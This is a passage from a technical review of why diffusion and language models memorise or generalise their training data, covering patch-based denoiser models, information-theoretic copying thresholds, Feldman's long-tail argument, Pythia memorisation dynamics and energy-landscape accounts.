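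The formula also reproduced the networks' mistakes. Models trained on clothing sometimes generated trousers with three legs or tops with three sleeves, and the formula produced the same errors from the same noise. Late in generation, the details depend on patches a few pixels wide, so one part of the garment can turn into a leg regardless of how many legs there are elsewhere.

Networks can infer some information about position from the edges of an image. They usually pad the image with zeros, so a patch that contains this padding must lie near an edge. The version of the formula that best predicted most networks therefore matches edge patches only with other edge patches. When Kamb and Ganguli joined opposite edges instead of padding with zeros, both the formula and the networks trained on MNIST produced more texture and fewer recognisable digits. On faces, where eyes and mouths have regular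 positions, a U-Net behaved like the version that ties every patch to its original position.

Evidence from other networks is weaker but supports the same view. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* (2024) reports that averages over training patches approximate trained denoisers better than the ideal denoiser does, except at high noise. Kamb and Ganguli also tested a CIFAR-10 U-Net with self-attention, which lets each position use information from the whole image. Their formula had a median $r^2$ of 0.77, against 0.48 for the ideal denoiser. In many cases, the network's picture resembled the formula's mosaic, but with part of it formed into a coherent object.

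### When a patch identifies its source

A patch model can still copy if its patches are too informative. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (Hunt, Kamb and Ganguli, 2026) calculates where copying begins. In the paper's models, each pixel's value comes from a restricted observation of the noisy image, such as a patch. The model computes how likely each training image is to have produced that observation, then averages the training images, weighted by these probabilities.

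The calculation uses mutual information, the average amount by which an observation reduces uncertainty about the original image. Picking one image out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\ln N$ nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the observation $C$ carries $I$ nats about the original image, the uncertainty that remains about its source in the training set is

$$S=\max\,(0,\;\ln N-I).$$

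When $I$ is smaller than $\ln N$, several training images remain plausible and the model averages over them, which Hunt and colleagues call the generalising phase. When $I$ is larger, one training image has nearly all the weight, and the pixel takes its value from that image. The proof assumes large datasets and large patches, so the change is more gradual for small patches.

For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, $\ln N$ is about 10.8 nats. In the simplest case, all pixels vary independently with standard deviation $s$, and a patch of $m$ pixels carries

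$$I=\frac{m}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{s^{2}}{\sigma^{2}}\right).$$

When the noise is as strong as the picture, each pixel carries 0.35 nats of information. A 5-by-5 patch then carries 8.7 nats, which leaves 2.2 nats of uncertainty, or about nine equally plausible training images. A 7-by-7 patch carries 17 nats, which is enough to identify a single image. With only 5,000 training images, identifying one would take 8.5 nats, so even the 5-by-5 patch would be enough. Setting $I=\ln N$ gives the largest patch that does not identify a single training image at each noise level.

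| Noise relative to picture ($\sigma/s$) | Critical patch width for 50,000 images |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.7 pixels |
| 1 | 5.6 |
| 2 | 9.8 |
| 4 | 18.9 |
| 6.8 | 32 (the whole image) |

A denoiser that used the whole of a 32-by-32 greyscale image would start copying once the noise fell below 6.8 times the strength of the picture. To avoid copying until the noise fell to the strength of the picture, it would need about $10^{154}$ training images. A model that uses smaller patches of the image as the noise falls can avoid copying with 50,000.

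Neighbouring pixels in real images resemble each other, so each adds less new information and the permitted patches are larger than in the table. Hunt and colleagues measured the remaining uncertainty for 5-by-5 patches of CIFAR-10 and CelebA images, with training sets of 256 to 16,384 images. The information about the source rose as the noise fell and levelled off at $\ln N$, as predicted. They could not calculate the exact mutual information for real images, so they compared the measured curves with an upper bound based on how pixels vary together.

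The best patch size is usually close to the critical size. In one test at $\sigma=1$, 5-pixel patches gave poor results on both a training image and an unseen image, and 7-pixel patches gave the best result on the unseen image. With 15-pixel patches, the model restored the training image perfectly but failed on the unseen image.

The threshold may also explain why Gu and colleagues' network started copying once each training image had its own meaningless label. A unique label supplies the full 10.8 nats, no matter how little information the noisy image provides.

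"Memorisation" in this theory applies to each pixel separately. Distant pixels may take their values from different training images, as in the black-and-white mosaics. Crossing the threshold therefore produces a copied picture only if the pixels all take their values from the same image.

### The match is closest early in training

Hunt and colleagues also tested diffusion transformers and U-Nets with attention, which are larger networks that can use the whole image. They trained each on 10,000 images. They chose patch sizes by how well the analytic model denoised held-out images, rather than fitting them to the networks. The table gives the median $r^2$ after 30 and 400 passes through the training data.

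| Dataset | Transformer, 30 passes | Transformer, 400 | U-Net, 30 | U-Net, 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.905 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 0.866 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.906 | 0.881 | 0.901 | 0.870 |
| MNIST | 0.899 | 0.812 | 0.847 | 0.800 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.935 | 0.918 | 0.929 | 0.916 |

Agreement peaked at about 0.9 after roughly 10 to 30 passes and then declined slowly. According to Hunt and colleagues, the pictures change more visibly than one would expect from these figures. To get stable results so early, they also had to average the weights from several points in training and choose a particular prediction target. Without these steps, the overall colours of the images tended to fluctuate.

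The results greatly extend the range of networks that patch models describe. A transformer's attention can combine information from any two positions, but early in training, local patches predict its outputs about as well as they predict a U-Net's.

### Why larger images may not need far more data

Small patches prevent copying, but they discard information that a good denoiser needs. The theory therefore has to show that a patch can be large enough to denoise well but too small to reveal which image it came from.

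Hunt and colleagues estimate the required size from the way natural images vary. An image is a sum of waves, and the power of waves with spatial frequency $k$ (the number of cycles across a given distance) falls roughly as $A/k^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ close to 2. If $\alpha$ is exactly 2, the statistics look the same at every magnification, and the images are scale-invariant. Waves are useful to a denoiser as long as their power exceeds that of the noise, which gives a necessary patch width of about

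$$L_{\text{need}}=\left(\frac{\sigma^{2}}{A}\right)^{1/\alpha}.$$

For scale-invariant images, this width is proportional to $\sigma$. At high noise, the critical width is proportional to $\sigma\sqrt{\ln N}$. Because both widths grow in proportion to the noise, a dataset that is large enough for small images remains large enough for larger ones, without the exponential amount of data that the ideal denoiser needs.

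Natural images depart slightly from this ideal, with $\alpha=2-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ typically between 0.1 and 0.3. The logarithm of the required dataset size then grows with image width $L$ as $L^{\epsilon}$. If 50,000 images were just enough at a width of 32 pixels, the formula would require about 4.4 million at 1,024 pixels for $\epsilon=0.1$, and about 20 trillion for $\epsilon=0.3$. The real requirement depends on constants that the theory does not fix. Hunt and colleagues saw little sign of this growth in their experiments, but they used small images, so the result for high-resolution photographs is still largely theoretical.

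### Whether locality comes from the network or the images

Kamb and Ganguli attribute locality to convolution. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that it comes from the training images. They start from the best linear denoiser, known as the Wiener filter, which is built from the average image and the covariance matrix. The same formula explained much of the agreement between models trained on different faces.

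The covariance matrix splits images into independent patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. The Wiener filter keeps a fraction $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ of a pattern with variance $v$. At high noise, only broad patterns survive, so each output pixel depends on a wide area. As the noise falls, finer patterns survive too, and the area shrinks towards the pixel. The filter therefore reproduces the change from large to small patches without a convolutional network. *Ambient Diffusion Policy* (2026), a paper on robot learning, proves that a power-law spectrum makes the best denoiser local for Gaussian data whose statistics are the same at every position.

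Lukoianov and colleagues measured which input pixels affected a given output pixel in a U-Net and a diffusion transformer trained on CIFAR-10. The two networks used similar compact regions, which also resembled those of the Wiener filter. On aligned celebrity portraits, the regions were not compact. A pixel near one eye also depended on the other eye, because eyes tend to look alike.

They then changed the data to test whether the region of the input that influences the network's output would change too. They added a letter W in a random colour to each CIFAR-10 image, faint in one version of the experiment, so that the pixels inside the W varied together across the dataset. In a U-Net trained on these images, a W-shaped region influenced the output even at low noise, when the region is normally small, so convolution had not confined the network to a compact patch.

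Finally, they replaced Kamb and Ganguli's square patches with the pixels whose weight in the Wiener filter is at least 2% of the largest weight. The first version of their paper gives these average $r^2$ values for predictions of a U-Net's images. A negative value means the prediction was worse than using the image's average.

| Prediction | CIFAR-10 | CelebA-HQ | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal denoiser | −0.55 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
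| Kamb and Ganguli's square patches | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.28 |
| Wiener filter | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Lukoianov and colleagues' patches | 0.59 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Same network, different random start | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Square patches score 0.30 on CIFAR-10 here, although Kamb and Ganguli reported about 0.90. The two teams trained different networks, and one averaged its scores while the other took medians. It is unclear which difference matters most, so neither figure should be treated as a general measure of how well patches explain diffusion. Comparisons within the table are safer. Patches derived from the data score better than square ones, but on CIFAR-10 and MNIST a second network still predicts the first network's outputs far better than any formula in the table does.

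Lukoianov and colleagues conclude that the architecture mainly captures patterns of locality already present in the data. But those patterns alone cannot make a denoiser local, because the ideal denoiser, which has the lowest loss on the same images, compares its whole input with whole training images. They derive locality by assuming that each output pixel's sensitivity to the input pixels is the same for every input, which makes the denoiser linear. Something in the network or its training must therefore keep the network close to this linear solution.

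Kadkhodaie and colleagues' experiment with rearranged faces suggests that the architecture is part of the answer. Rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way only reorders the covariance matrix, so the Wiener filter would denoise the rearranged faces exactly as well as the originals. A convolutional network did much worse on the rearranged faces. It can learn some long-range relationships, as the letter W shows, but it evidently learns relationships between neighbouring pixels more easily.

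Levine and Weiss (2026), in *Diffusion Models, Denoiser Architecture and Creativity*, trained several U-Nets with different architectures on the same 1,000 CelebA images and started generation from the same noise. A U-Net repeatedly shrinks the picture and then enlarges it, and each extra shrinking step widens the input area that can affect an output pixel. With the usual three shrinking steps, the network generated new and fairly realistic faces. With four it mostly copied training images, and with two its faces were badly distorted.

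Other changes altered the outputs without changing the size of that area. Reducing the number of channels (the features the network computes at each position) made the faces blurry, and joining opposite edges of the image made the network ignore position. Levine and Weiss also trained fully connected networks, which have no built-in locality, on 1,000 images. A network with 1,000 units in its hidden layer copied the images, while networks with 500 or 100 units did not. A narrow network can therefore avoid copying even without locality, as the capacity view predicts.

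Their theory describes how an architecture can discard much of the information in the data. A linear denoiser can generate only a Gaussian distribution with the data's mean and covariance, so two datasets that share these give the same model. A denoiser built from polynomials of degree $d$ depends only on the first $2d$ moments of the data, the averages of products of up to $2d$ pixel values. Such restrictions can stop a model from copying, but the images it generates can still be implausible. Levine and Weiss conclude that a model succeeds only when its architecture's biases suit the data.

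Both architecture and image statistics affected how An and colleagues' transformers generalised. With 10 training images, attention followed much the same pattern regardless of position. With 100,000, it concentrated on the area around each position, although nothing in the architecture required this, so the transformer must have learned locality from the data. The researchers then imposed locality by restricting attention in the first 6 of 12 layers to windows between 3 and 13 positions wide. This reduced the gap between training and unseen images on all six datasets tested. It also improved the quality of generated images with 10,000 training images, but with 100,000 it made little difference or slightly reduced quality. Built-in locality seems to help most when there are too few examples to learn it from.

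A more recent paper, *Filtered Posterior Mean Collections* (Niedoba, Zwartsenberg and Wood, 2026), narrows the difference between the analytic models. It expresses the earlier patch models in one framework and replaces hard-edged patches with weights that can fade gradually. Niedoba and colleagues adjusted these weights to imitate a trained CIFAR-10 network, which reduced the errors of all three models they tested, especially at intermediate noise. The adjusted weights also looked more like the smooth Wiener filter than the hard-edged patches did, which fits the statistical account. But they fitted the weights to the network's own outputs, so the better match describes what the network does without explaining why it learned to do it.

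### Late training, long-range structure and text

The patch models give the best denoiser under a restriction, but they don't predict how long a network will stay within that restriction during training. Most modern image networks can use the whole picture, and in the experiments on training time, networks with enough capacity eventually copied small datasets. Hunt and colleagues' declining $r^2$ values may show networks starting to move away from local solutions, although a network can also depart from a patch model by learning real structure that the patches miss. The two views would be compatible if gradient descent found local solutions first and whole-image comparisons much later. That order doesn't follow from Hunt and colleagues' theory, which leaves out learning dynamics and other biases, such as a preference for linear functions.

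Even before a model starts copying, patches don't fully explain the long-range structure of its images. They can explain why a model generates a third trouser leg, but not how a better model avoids one. On MNIST, where a digit depends on strokes in different parts of the image, the best formula in Lukoianov and colleagues' comparison reached only 0.49. They note that covariances describe only how pairs of pixels vary together, while networks can learn relationships among many pixels at once. Levine and Weiss found that adding patches to their polynomial denoisers was not enough to produce good new images. Attention evidently provides some of the missing coherence, but Kamb and Ganguli leave the theory of how it does this to future work.

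The tests also used small images without text prompts. Systems such as Stable Diffusion generate a compressed representation of the picture and follow a written description, which can help to identify a training image. The experiment with meaningless labels suggests that the information threshold could include the prompt, but Hunt and colleagues tested the threshold only on patches.

None of these models covers autoregressive text. A language model receives its context without noise, and a sentence or two may be enough to identify the source document. Longer prompts make copying more likely, as Cooper and colleagues found with *Beloved*. But most passages from Books3 could not be extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, even though a 50-token prompt will often occur in only one book. Restricted information therefore can't be the main reason that language models rarely reproduce their training data.

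## The view that memorising and generalising work together

Some researchers argue that a language model can memorise and generalise at once, and that memorising can even improve its performance on new material, because good writing needs both. English speakers form "jumped" from "jump" by a rule that also covers new verbs, but they have to learn "went" and the capital of France individually. Explanations based on capacity, timing and architecture all describe what stops a model from memorising, as if memorising were the alternative to generalising, which is doubtful for language.

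### Why a learner has to store rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) makes this argument for classification. Real data fall into subpopulations, such as one species of bird photographed in one setting. A few are common and many are rare, so a typical training set contains only one example from each of many subpopulations. Some of these single examples are outliers, so rare that the learner will probably never see another like them. Others come from subpopulations with a frequency of about $1/n$, where $n$ is the size of the training set, and the learner will probably see more of those. It can't tell from one example which kind it has.

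Suppose a learner has to label photographs of mushrooms as edible or poisonous, and that knowing the label for one species does not help with any other. It has 1,000 training photographs. There are 100 species that each make up 1 in 1,000 of all photographs, and 1,000 rarer species that each make up 1 in 100,000. Common species make up the rest. On average, about 37 species from the first group and 10 from the second will occur exactly once in the training set. If the learner does not memorise those 47 labels, it has to guess when the species appear again. The 37 species account for 3.7% of future photographs and the 10 rarer ones for 0.01%. Half the guesses will be right, so not memorising lowers accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points. Memorising the 10 rarer species adds almost nothing, but the learner cannot distinguish them from the other 37, so it has to memorise all 47 labels to get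 the full benefit.

Feldman proves a general version of this result:

$$\text{error}\;\ge\;\text{lowest possible error}+\tau_1\,\mathbb{E}[m],\qquad \tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^{2}(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}.$$

Here $m$ is the number of single examples that the trained model mislabels, $\alpha$ is the frequency of a subpopulation, and $\tau_1$ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that occurred once, about $0.79/n$ for the mushrooms. Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case, in which the $i$-th most common of 50,000 items has a frequency proportional to $1/i$. In a training set of 50,000 examples, about 17% are single, and $\tau_1$ is about $0.47/n$. If there are ten equally common labels, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that doesn't fit the single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher. If hardly any subpopulations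 have frequencies near $1/n$, this increase is negligible.

The theory predicts that particular training images improve accuracy on particular unseen ones. Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang later found such pairs in MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The two images in each pair were unusual but looked alike, and removing the one in the training set made the model much less accurate on the one in the test set. The survey *SoK* (2023) points out that models also memorise mislabelled and useless examples from the tail, which don't help with any test example. According to another survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), it is unclear how closely the theoretical settings resemble typical datasets.

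Feldman's theorem concerns labels, whereas a generative model has to produce whole images or texts. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) argue in *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them, which is a little closer to generation.

### One network for a rule and its exceptions

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, ask when a single network can do both jobs well. Their training set consists of $n$ random Gaussian inputs in $d$ dimensions, each labelled +1 or −1. Most labels follow a rule,

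$$y=\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{w_\star\cdot x}{\sqrt d}\right),$$

where $w_\star$ is a direction that the learner has to discover. The remaining fraction $\varepsilon$ are "facts", whose labels are random. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts, and to it they look just like labelling errors. Work on benign overfitting asks whether a model can fit such errors without harm. In the Rules-and-Facts model, recalling them is half of the task, and the other half is applying the rule to new inputs.

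Farné and colleagues derive formulas for both kinds of error when $n$ and $d$ are very large and their ratio is fixed. The formulas cover linear classifiers, random-features networks and kernel regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of an input's similarities to the training examples. A linear classifier can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts, because it would get half the facts wrong if it learned the rule perfectly, and fitting the facts makes it follow the rule less closely.

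Kernel regression can do both. Only two properties of the similarity function affect its results, so a simple function can stand for all the others:

$$K(\rho)=\mu_1^{2}\,\rho+\mu_\star^{2}\,\rho^{2}.$$

The overlap $\rho$ of an input with itself is 1, and the overlap of two different random inputs is close to 0. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical overlap between different inputs is 0.01, and its square is 0.0001. The first term therefore lets all the training examples contribute to learning the rule. The second term is nearly zero except at a training example itself, so the model can use it to fit that example's label while barely changing its predictions elsewhere.

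With a squared-error loss, the model recalls every fact and also learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can if

$$\frac{\mu_\star^{2}}{\mu_1^{2}}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^{2}}-1.$$

The ratio is about 0.94 when a tenth of the labels are facts and 5.3 when half are. If the second term is larger than this ratio, the model still recalls every fact but learns the rule less well. If it is smaller, the model needs regularisation to learn the rule equally well, and regularisation makes it forget some facts. With a tenth of the labels as facts and two rule-following examples per dimension, the balanced model mislabels 20.8% of new inputs, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method.

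This small gap widens with more data. Quadrupling the training set halves the model's error on the rule but quarters the error of the best possible method. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can improve at the faster rate while also storing the facts.

They also built an image version from 6,144 CIFAR-10 pictures, in which cats and dogs had their correct labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They trained a four-layer convolutional network, froze everything except its final layer, and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. The version that classified unseen cats and dogs most accurately still gave every car its assigned label. When the frozen features were random instead of learned, the most accurate version got a substantial fraction of the car labels wrong. Training can evidently produce features that support both generalising and memorising, though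 the experiment doesn't show how.

In this model, the facts never help the learner find the rule, because they are noise that it has to separate from the rule. The model therefore shows that memorising and generalising can coexist, which is weaker than Feldman's conclusion that storing one example improves predictions on others. Farné and colleagues leave any active interaction between memorising and generalising to future work.

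### When language models start to memorise

In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) tracked memorisation during the training of Pythia, a family of language models with public training data and saved copies from many points in training. They counted a sequence as memorised if the final model, given its first 32 tokens, predicted each of the next 32 correctly. They compared 32 "recited" sequences, which occur more than five times in the training data, with 32 "recollected" ones, which occur at most five times. Two control groups of the same size contained sequences that occur about as often but that the model had not memorised.

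In the 1-billion-parameter model, the loss on recited sequences diverged from the loss on the controls by step 256, and the loss on recollected sequences did so by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's first choice was correct for more than 80% of the tokens in memorised sequences, almost double the share for the controls. Its score on BLiMP, which tests whether a model prefers a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, first levelled off at about the same time. Eichin and colleagues conclude that Pythia memorises while, or even before, it develops basic linguistic competence. In the diffusion experiments, by contrast, models trained on enough data began copying after their samples were already good.

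The evidence for early memorising is weaker for the rare sequences. A sequence that occurs at most five times during training will usually not have occurred in the first 1%. Its low loss at step 1,000 therefore can't come mainly from memorising, and more likely means the text was easier to predict from the start. A plateau on BLiMP also doesn't mean the model has finished learning to generalise, because BLiMP tests only grammar.

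Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, found the opposite order in small transformers trained on an artificial language. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten. Each sentence uses one word from each category, with five categories in a fixed order and the sixth at the start or end. Encoding a sentence would take 35.4 bits using only the number of words in the language, and 20.9 bits using a perfect model of the grammar. If a model encodes a training sentence in fewer than 20.9 bits, it must have stored something about that sentence.

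At first, the loss on training sentences and unseen sentences fell together towards 20.9 bits. In the larger models, the loss on training sentences later dropped below this level while the loss on unseen sentences rose. As in the diffusion models, memorising came later and damaged what the models had already learned. The smallest model's loss stayed close to 20.9 bits on both sets of sentences.

The difference from Pythia may come from the data. The artificial language has no exceptions, so storing one sentence does not help predict others. The models also trained on the same sentences for up to a million steps. Natural text is full of names, quotations and idioms, and Pythia trained on most of its text only about once.

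### Why some text needs repetition

Eichin and colleagues also examined why the model memorises some sequences after a few occurrences while others need many. They split the change in a sequence's loss caused by one part of a weight update into three factors:

$$\Delta\ell(x)=-\lVert\Phi(x)\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert\,\cos(\Phi(x),u).$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the gradient of the loss on sequence $x$, averaged over the step, and $u$ is the part of the update being considered. Training subtracts $u$ from the weights, so the cosine is positive when this lowers the loss on $x$ and negative when it raises the loss.

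To measure how much training on a sequence helps the model memorise it, they inserted the sequence into a training batch at each saved copy of the model. For most of training, the cosine was 0.3 to 0.4 for recited sequences, about 0.25 for recollected ones and about 0.18 for the controls. The influence of other training text differed more sharply. For recited sequences it was negative from step 256 and became more so, which means that training on other text kept erasing them and repetition had to restore them. For recollected sequences it was close to zero, so they could stay memorised without repetition. Learning from other text therefore works against memorising repeated passages and has little effect on memorising rare ones.

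Eichin and colleagues next ranked the model's internal weights by how much they contributed to memorising the sampled sequences, then set the highest-ranked to zero in the finished model. With a ranking from step 2,000, zeroing about one weight in 5,000 stopped nearly all exact reproduction. With rankings from later in training, one in 50,000 was enough. Some of the weights that matter for recall can therefore be identified very early in training. In the smaller interventions, the loss on the control sequences changed by less than 0.1, but these were only 64 short passages, which is a narrow test of the model's general abilities.

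Tirumala and colleagues reported in 2022 that larger language models memorise faster and forget less. Eichin and colleagues confirm that larger models forget less, and find that other text and weight decay erase less of what these models have stored. However, they do not find that larger models memorise faster. Their samples are small and come from a single model family, so the disagreement remains unresolved.

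### Memories as valleys in a landscape

Pham's doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), proposes that memorising and generalising are two outcomes of the same process. The idea comes from associative memories such as the Hopfield network, which John Hopfield described in 1982. These networks assign an energy to every possible state, and each stored pattern sits at the bottom of an energy valley. Given a damaged pattern, the network moves downhill until it reaches the bottom. The starting points that lead to the same valley bottom form its basin of attraction.

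A classical network of $N$ units can store about $0.14N$ random patterns. Beyond that, the patterns interfere, and valleys appear that match no stored pattern. Pham argues that these "spurious states", which researchers long regarded as errors, are the first signs of generalisation.

For a diffusion model that has learned the empirical score exactly, the energy is

$$E(x)=-2\sigma^{2}\log\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert^{2}}{2\sigma^{2}}\right),$$

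where $N$ is now the number of training examples $y_i$. Moving downhill on this surface means moving towards the output of the ideal denoiser. With training points at −1 and +1, the energy becomes

$$E(x)=x^{2}+1-2\sigma^{2}\log\!\left(2\cosh\frac{x}{\sigma^{2}}\right).$$

At noise variance 0.1, there is a valley at each training point, and a hill 0.86 high separates the two valleys. As the variance rises, the valleys move towards each other, and above a variance of 1 they merge into one valley at zero, which matches neither training point.

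Adding more examples also brings valleys closer together. Pham trained diffusion models on points drawn from a circle. With two training points, the valleys were at those points. With nine, some valleys appeared away from the training points, and with 1,000, a single valley ran around the whole circle. For unlimited data and low noise, the energy is approximately $(R-1)^2$, where $R$ is the distance from the centre. A sample then moves to the circle but isn't drawn to any particular point on it.

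For images, Pham trained models on four datasets, with training sets ranging from two images to the full collection, and generated four times as many samples as there were training images. Samples close to a training image counted as memorised. Those close to another sample but not to any training image counted as spurious, and the rest as generalised. Spurious samples were most common at the training set sizes where models shifted from copying to producing new images. One spurious sample was a shirt with a single sleeve, which the model generated repeatedly although it was not in the training data. When Pham added noise to samples and let the model remove it, the model could recover memorised and spurious images from higher noise levels than generalised ones, so the memorised and spurious images had larger basins of attraction.

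### Whether the landscape explains generalisation

The energy formula does not by itself explain why trained models generalise. The valleys merge only while the noise is strong compared with the distance between training examples. By the end of generation the noise has almost gone, and the exact energy has a separate valley for every distinct training image, however many there are. A trained network that generalises must therefore be smoothing the landscape, much as Kaiser and Kollmann's toy model blurred each training point. The energy formula does not determine the amount of smoothing, which depends on the network's size, training time and architecture, the factors covered by the other views. Pham suggests that Kamb and Ganguli's patch mosaics may be how models build the new valleys, but does not claim to have proved that spurious states cause generalisation.

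The account still does more than redescribe the results, because it led Pham to look for an intermediate stage in which models repeatedly generate the same new image. Explanations based on limited capacity or late memorising don't obviously imply such a stage. But the measurements depend on the chosen distance thresholds, and drawing more samples reveals more of these repeated images.

Pham also studied text diffusion models with about 24 to 384 million parameters, which generate text by repeatedly revising random tokens. Models trained on little data restored corrupted training sentences perfectly but altered unseen sentences, even ones without errors. As the dataset grew, the models got worse at restoring training sentences and better at restoring unseen ones, until they restored both at the same rate.

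Pham presents this as memorisation and generalisation coexisting in one model. But when the two rates are equal, the test no longer shows that the model treats training sentences differently. The model may still restore many words with confidence, though Pham suggests these may be function words and common idioms, which it could predict without storing a particular sentence. The evidence for coexistence is therefore stronger at intermediate dataset sizes than at the largest.

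### Rare examples in diffusion models

This view holds only up to a point for diffusion models, because one that memorises its whole training set can't generate anything new. A classifier or a language model can also store one example exactly and still generalise elsewhere because of the gaps between training examples, but a diffusion model's training covers those gaps.

A diffusion model can still memorise a few images and generalise otherwise, as Stable Diffusion does. But Feldman's reason for memorising rare examples applies only partly to generative models. One labelled photograph of a rare mushroom can be enough for a classifier to label the whole species correctly. A generator has to produce images of the species from many angles and in different light, and one photograph doesn't show that variety. If it repeats the photograph, it adds nothing new, and if it ignores the photograph,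 it leaves the species out. To produce new images of the species, it has to apply what it has learned from other mushrooms.

Many facts in text don't have this variety. A war started in only one year, so a model that reproduces that year exactly is matching the true distribution, not overfitting. It can also use the stored year in a sentence that no one has written before.

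## Whether avoiding copies amounts to learning the data distribution

A model that no longer copies its training data produces new samples, but they may still lack fidelity to the data distribution. Researchers therefore disagree about how much is left to explain once they know why a model doesn't copy.

### Four training settings and their effects

Marion and Wu measured novelty and fidelity in the same experiments. They trained U-Nets with 3 to 201 million parameters on CIFAR-10 subsets of 2,048 to 16,384 images, using batches of 16 to 128 images and learning rates from $10^{-5}$ to $4\times10^{-4}$. They treated memorisation as starting when the loss on unseen images began to diverge from the training loss. They measured fidelity with FID and the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the features of two sets of images onto many lines and measures how far apart the sets are on each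 line. They recorded the smallest distance each model reached before it began to memorise.

To compare runs, they rescaled the number of training steps $\tau$:

$$T=\tau\cdot\frac{2048}{N}\cdot\frac{B}{16}\cdot\frac{\eta}{10^{-5}},$$

where $N$ is the number of training images, $B$ the batch size and $\eta$ the learning rate. On this scale, the curves for different dataset sizes coincided until memorisation began. A model with eight times as many images therefore takes eight times as many steps to start memorising, as Bonnaire and colleagues and Favero and colleagues had found. The curves for different batch sizes coincided too, but those for different learning rates did not.

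| Change | Start of memorisation | Best fidelity before it |
|---|---|---|
| More training images | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Larger network | Sooner | Better |
| Smaller batches | Later, in proportion | Better |
| Higher learning rate | Later than the step size alone would predict | Better |

Those two teams found that the number of weight updates determines when memorisation starts, but in Marion and Wu's batch-size runs, the starting point depended on how often the network had seen each image. The studies used different networks and training settings, and it is unclear which difference explains the conflicting results.

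The effect of network size is harder to reconcile with the capacity view. Enlarging the network and shrinking the dataset both make memorisation start earlier, but a larger network improves fidelity while a smaller dataset reduces it. If only the ratio of capacity to data mattered, the two changes would have the same effect. The learning-rate result also goes beyond existing theory, because Wu and colleagues' argument about large steps concerns which solutions training can settle on, and fidelity improved here while training was still under way.

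### Distances that do not detect copying

Marion and Wu found almost no difference between a model's distance to its training images and its distance to unseen ones, even as the model went from generating new images to generating copies. This follows from the triangle inequality. For generated images $G$ and any true distance $d$,

$$\lvert d(G,\text{train})-d(G,\text{test})\rvert\;\le\; d(\text{train},\text{test}).$$

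The right-hand side is small because both sets come from CIFAR-10, so a model that reproduces its training set scores about as well against the test set. The loss on unseen images reveals memorisation, but it is a poor measure of how good the generated images look. None of the tracked metrics covers both novelty and fidelity.

The distances fell, rose and fell again, for both training images and unseen images. The researchers had expected them to fall with the loss and then rise once memorisation began. Ordinary overfitting can't explain the rise, because it would make the distances for training and unseen images diverge. For part of training, a model can have a low training loss and still generate images whose distribution is far from that of the data.

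Marion and Wu checked whether this happens because the network learns to remove strong and weak noise at different speeds, but the losses at separate noise levels showed no clear pattern. They point out a similar bump in Bonnaire and colleagues' FID curve for 1,024 faces, but saw none in their own ImageNet experiments, so it may not be a general feature of diffusion training.

### Whether the absence of copying is explained

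According to Marion and Wu, large diffusion models do not memorise because training on a large dataset ends long before the model would start to memorise. They consider this question "largely resolved" and want researchers to study what a model learns before memorisation would begin and how it comes to produce good images.

Other 2026 papers still treat the question as open. Hunt and colleagues write that how diffusion models learn complex distributions from limited data instead of memorising it is a "fundamental mystery". They disagree with Marion and Wu less than this suggests, because the mystery includes how a model can learn so much from so few examples, which Marion and Wu also consider unsolved. Gegenfurtner and colleagues describe the balance between memorising and generalising as an open problem, but they focus on the practical problem of making an already trained model copy less.

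A more substantial objection is that the evidence comes mostly from image models that are given either no prompt or only a broad class label. *Memorization and Malign Generalization in Conditional Diffusion Models with Random Features* (2026) considers models in which each training example has its own condition and users later supply new ones, and describes memorisation in this setting as largely unexplored. Models trained on long, specific captions come close to this setting. If each caption had only one image, a model that fit the training data exactly would return that image from any starting noise, and the training loss would not determine what the model does with a new caption.

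The way Marion and Wu date memorisation is also open to question. In *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026) trained the same network on two disjoint datasets and compared the generated images with each other and with the training data. They found a phase in which the loss on unseen images was still falling but the samples were already unusually close to training images. They attribute this to the order in which a network learns: first coarse structure, which hardly depends on the particular dataset, then finer features, which depend on it increasingly. If so, a developer who stops training when the loss on unseen images is lowest may already have a model whose samples are biased towards its training data. This makes the phase before memorisation less clean than Marion and Wu's account suggests, though it does not contradict the scaling of memorisation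 time.

### A model that neither copies nor learns

*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* describes a case where novelty and fidelity separate completely. It analyses very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training, with about as many examples as dimensions. Training goes through three phases:

- The network first learns an approximately linear denoiser based on the data's covariance. This is its best phase.
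- It then brings the training loss close to zero by adding narrow corrections around the noisy versions of each training example. Everywhere else, it comes to treat its input as pure noise and loses even the covariance.
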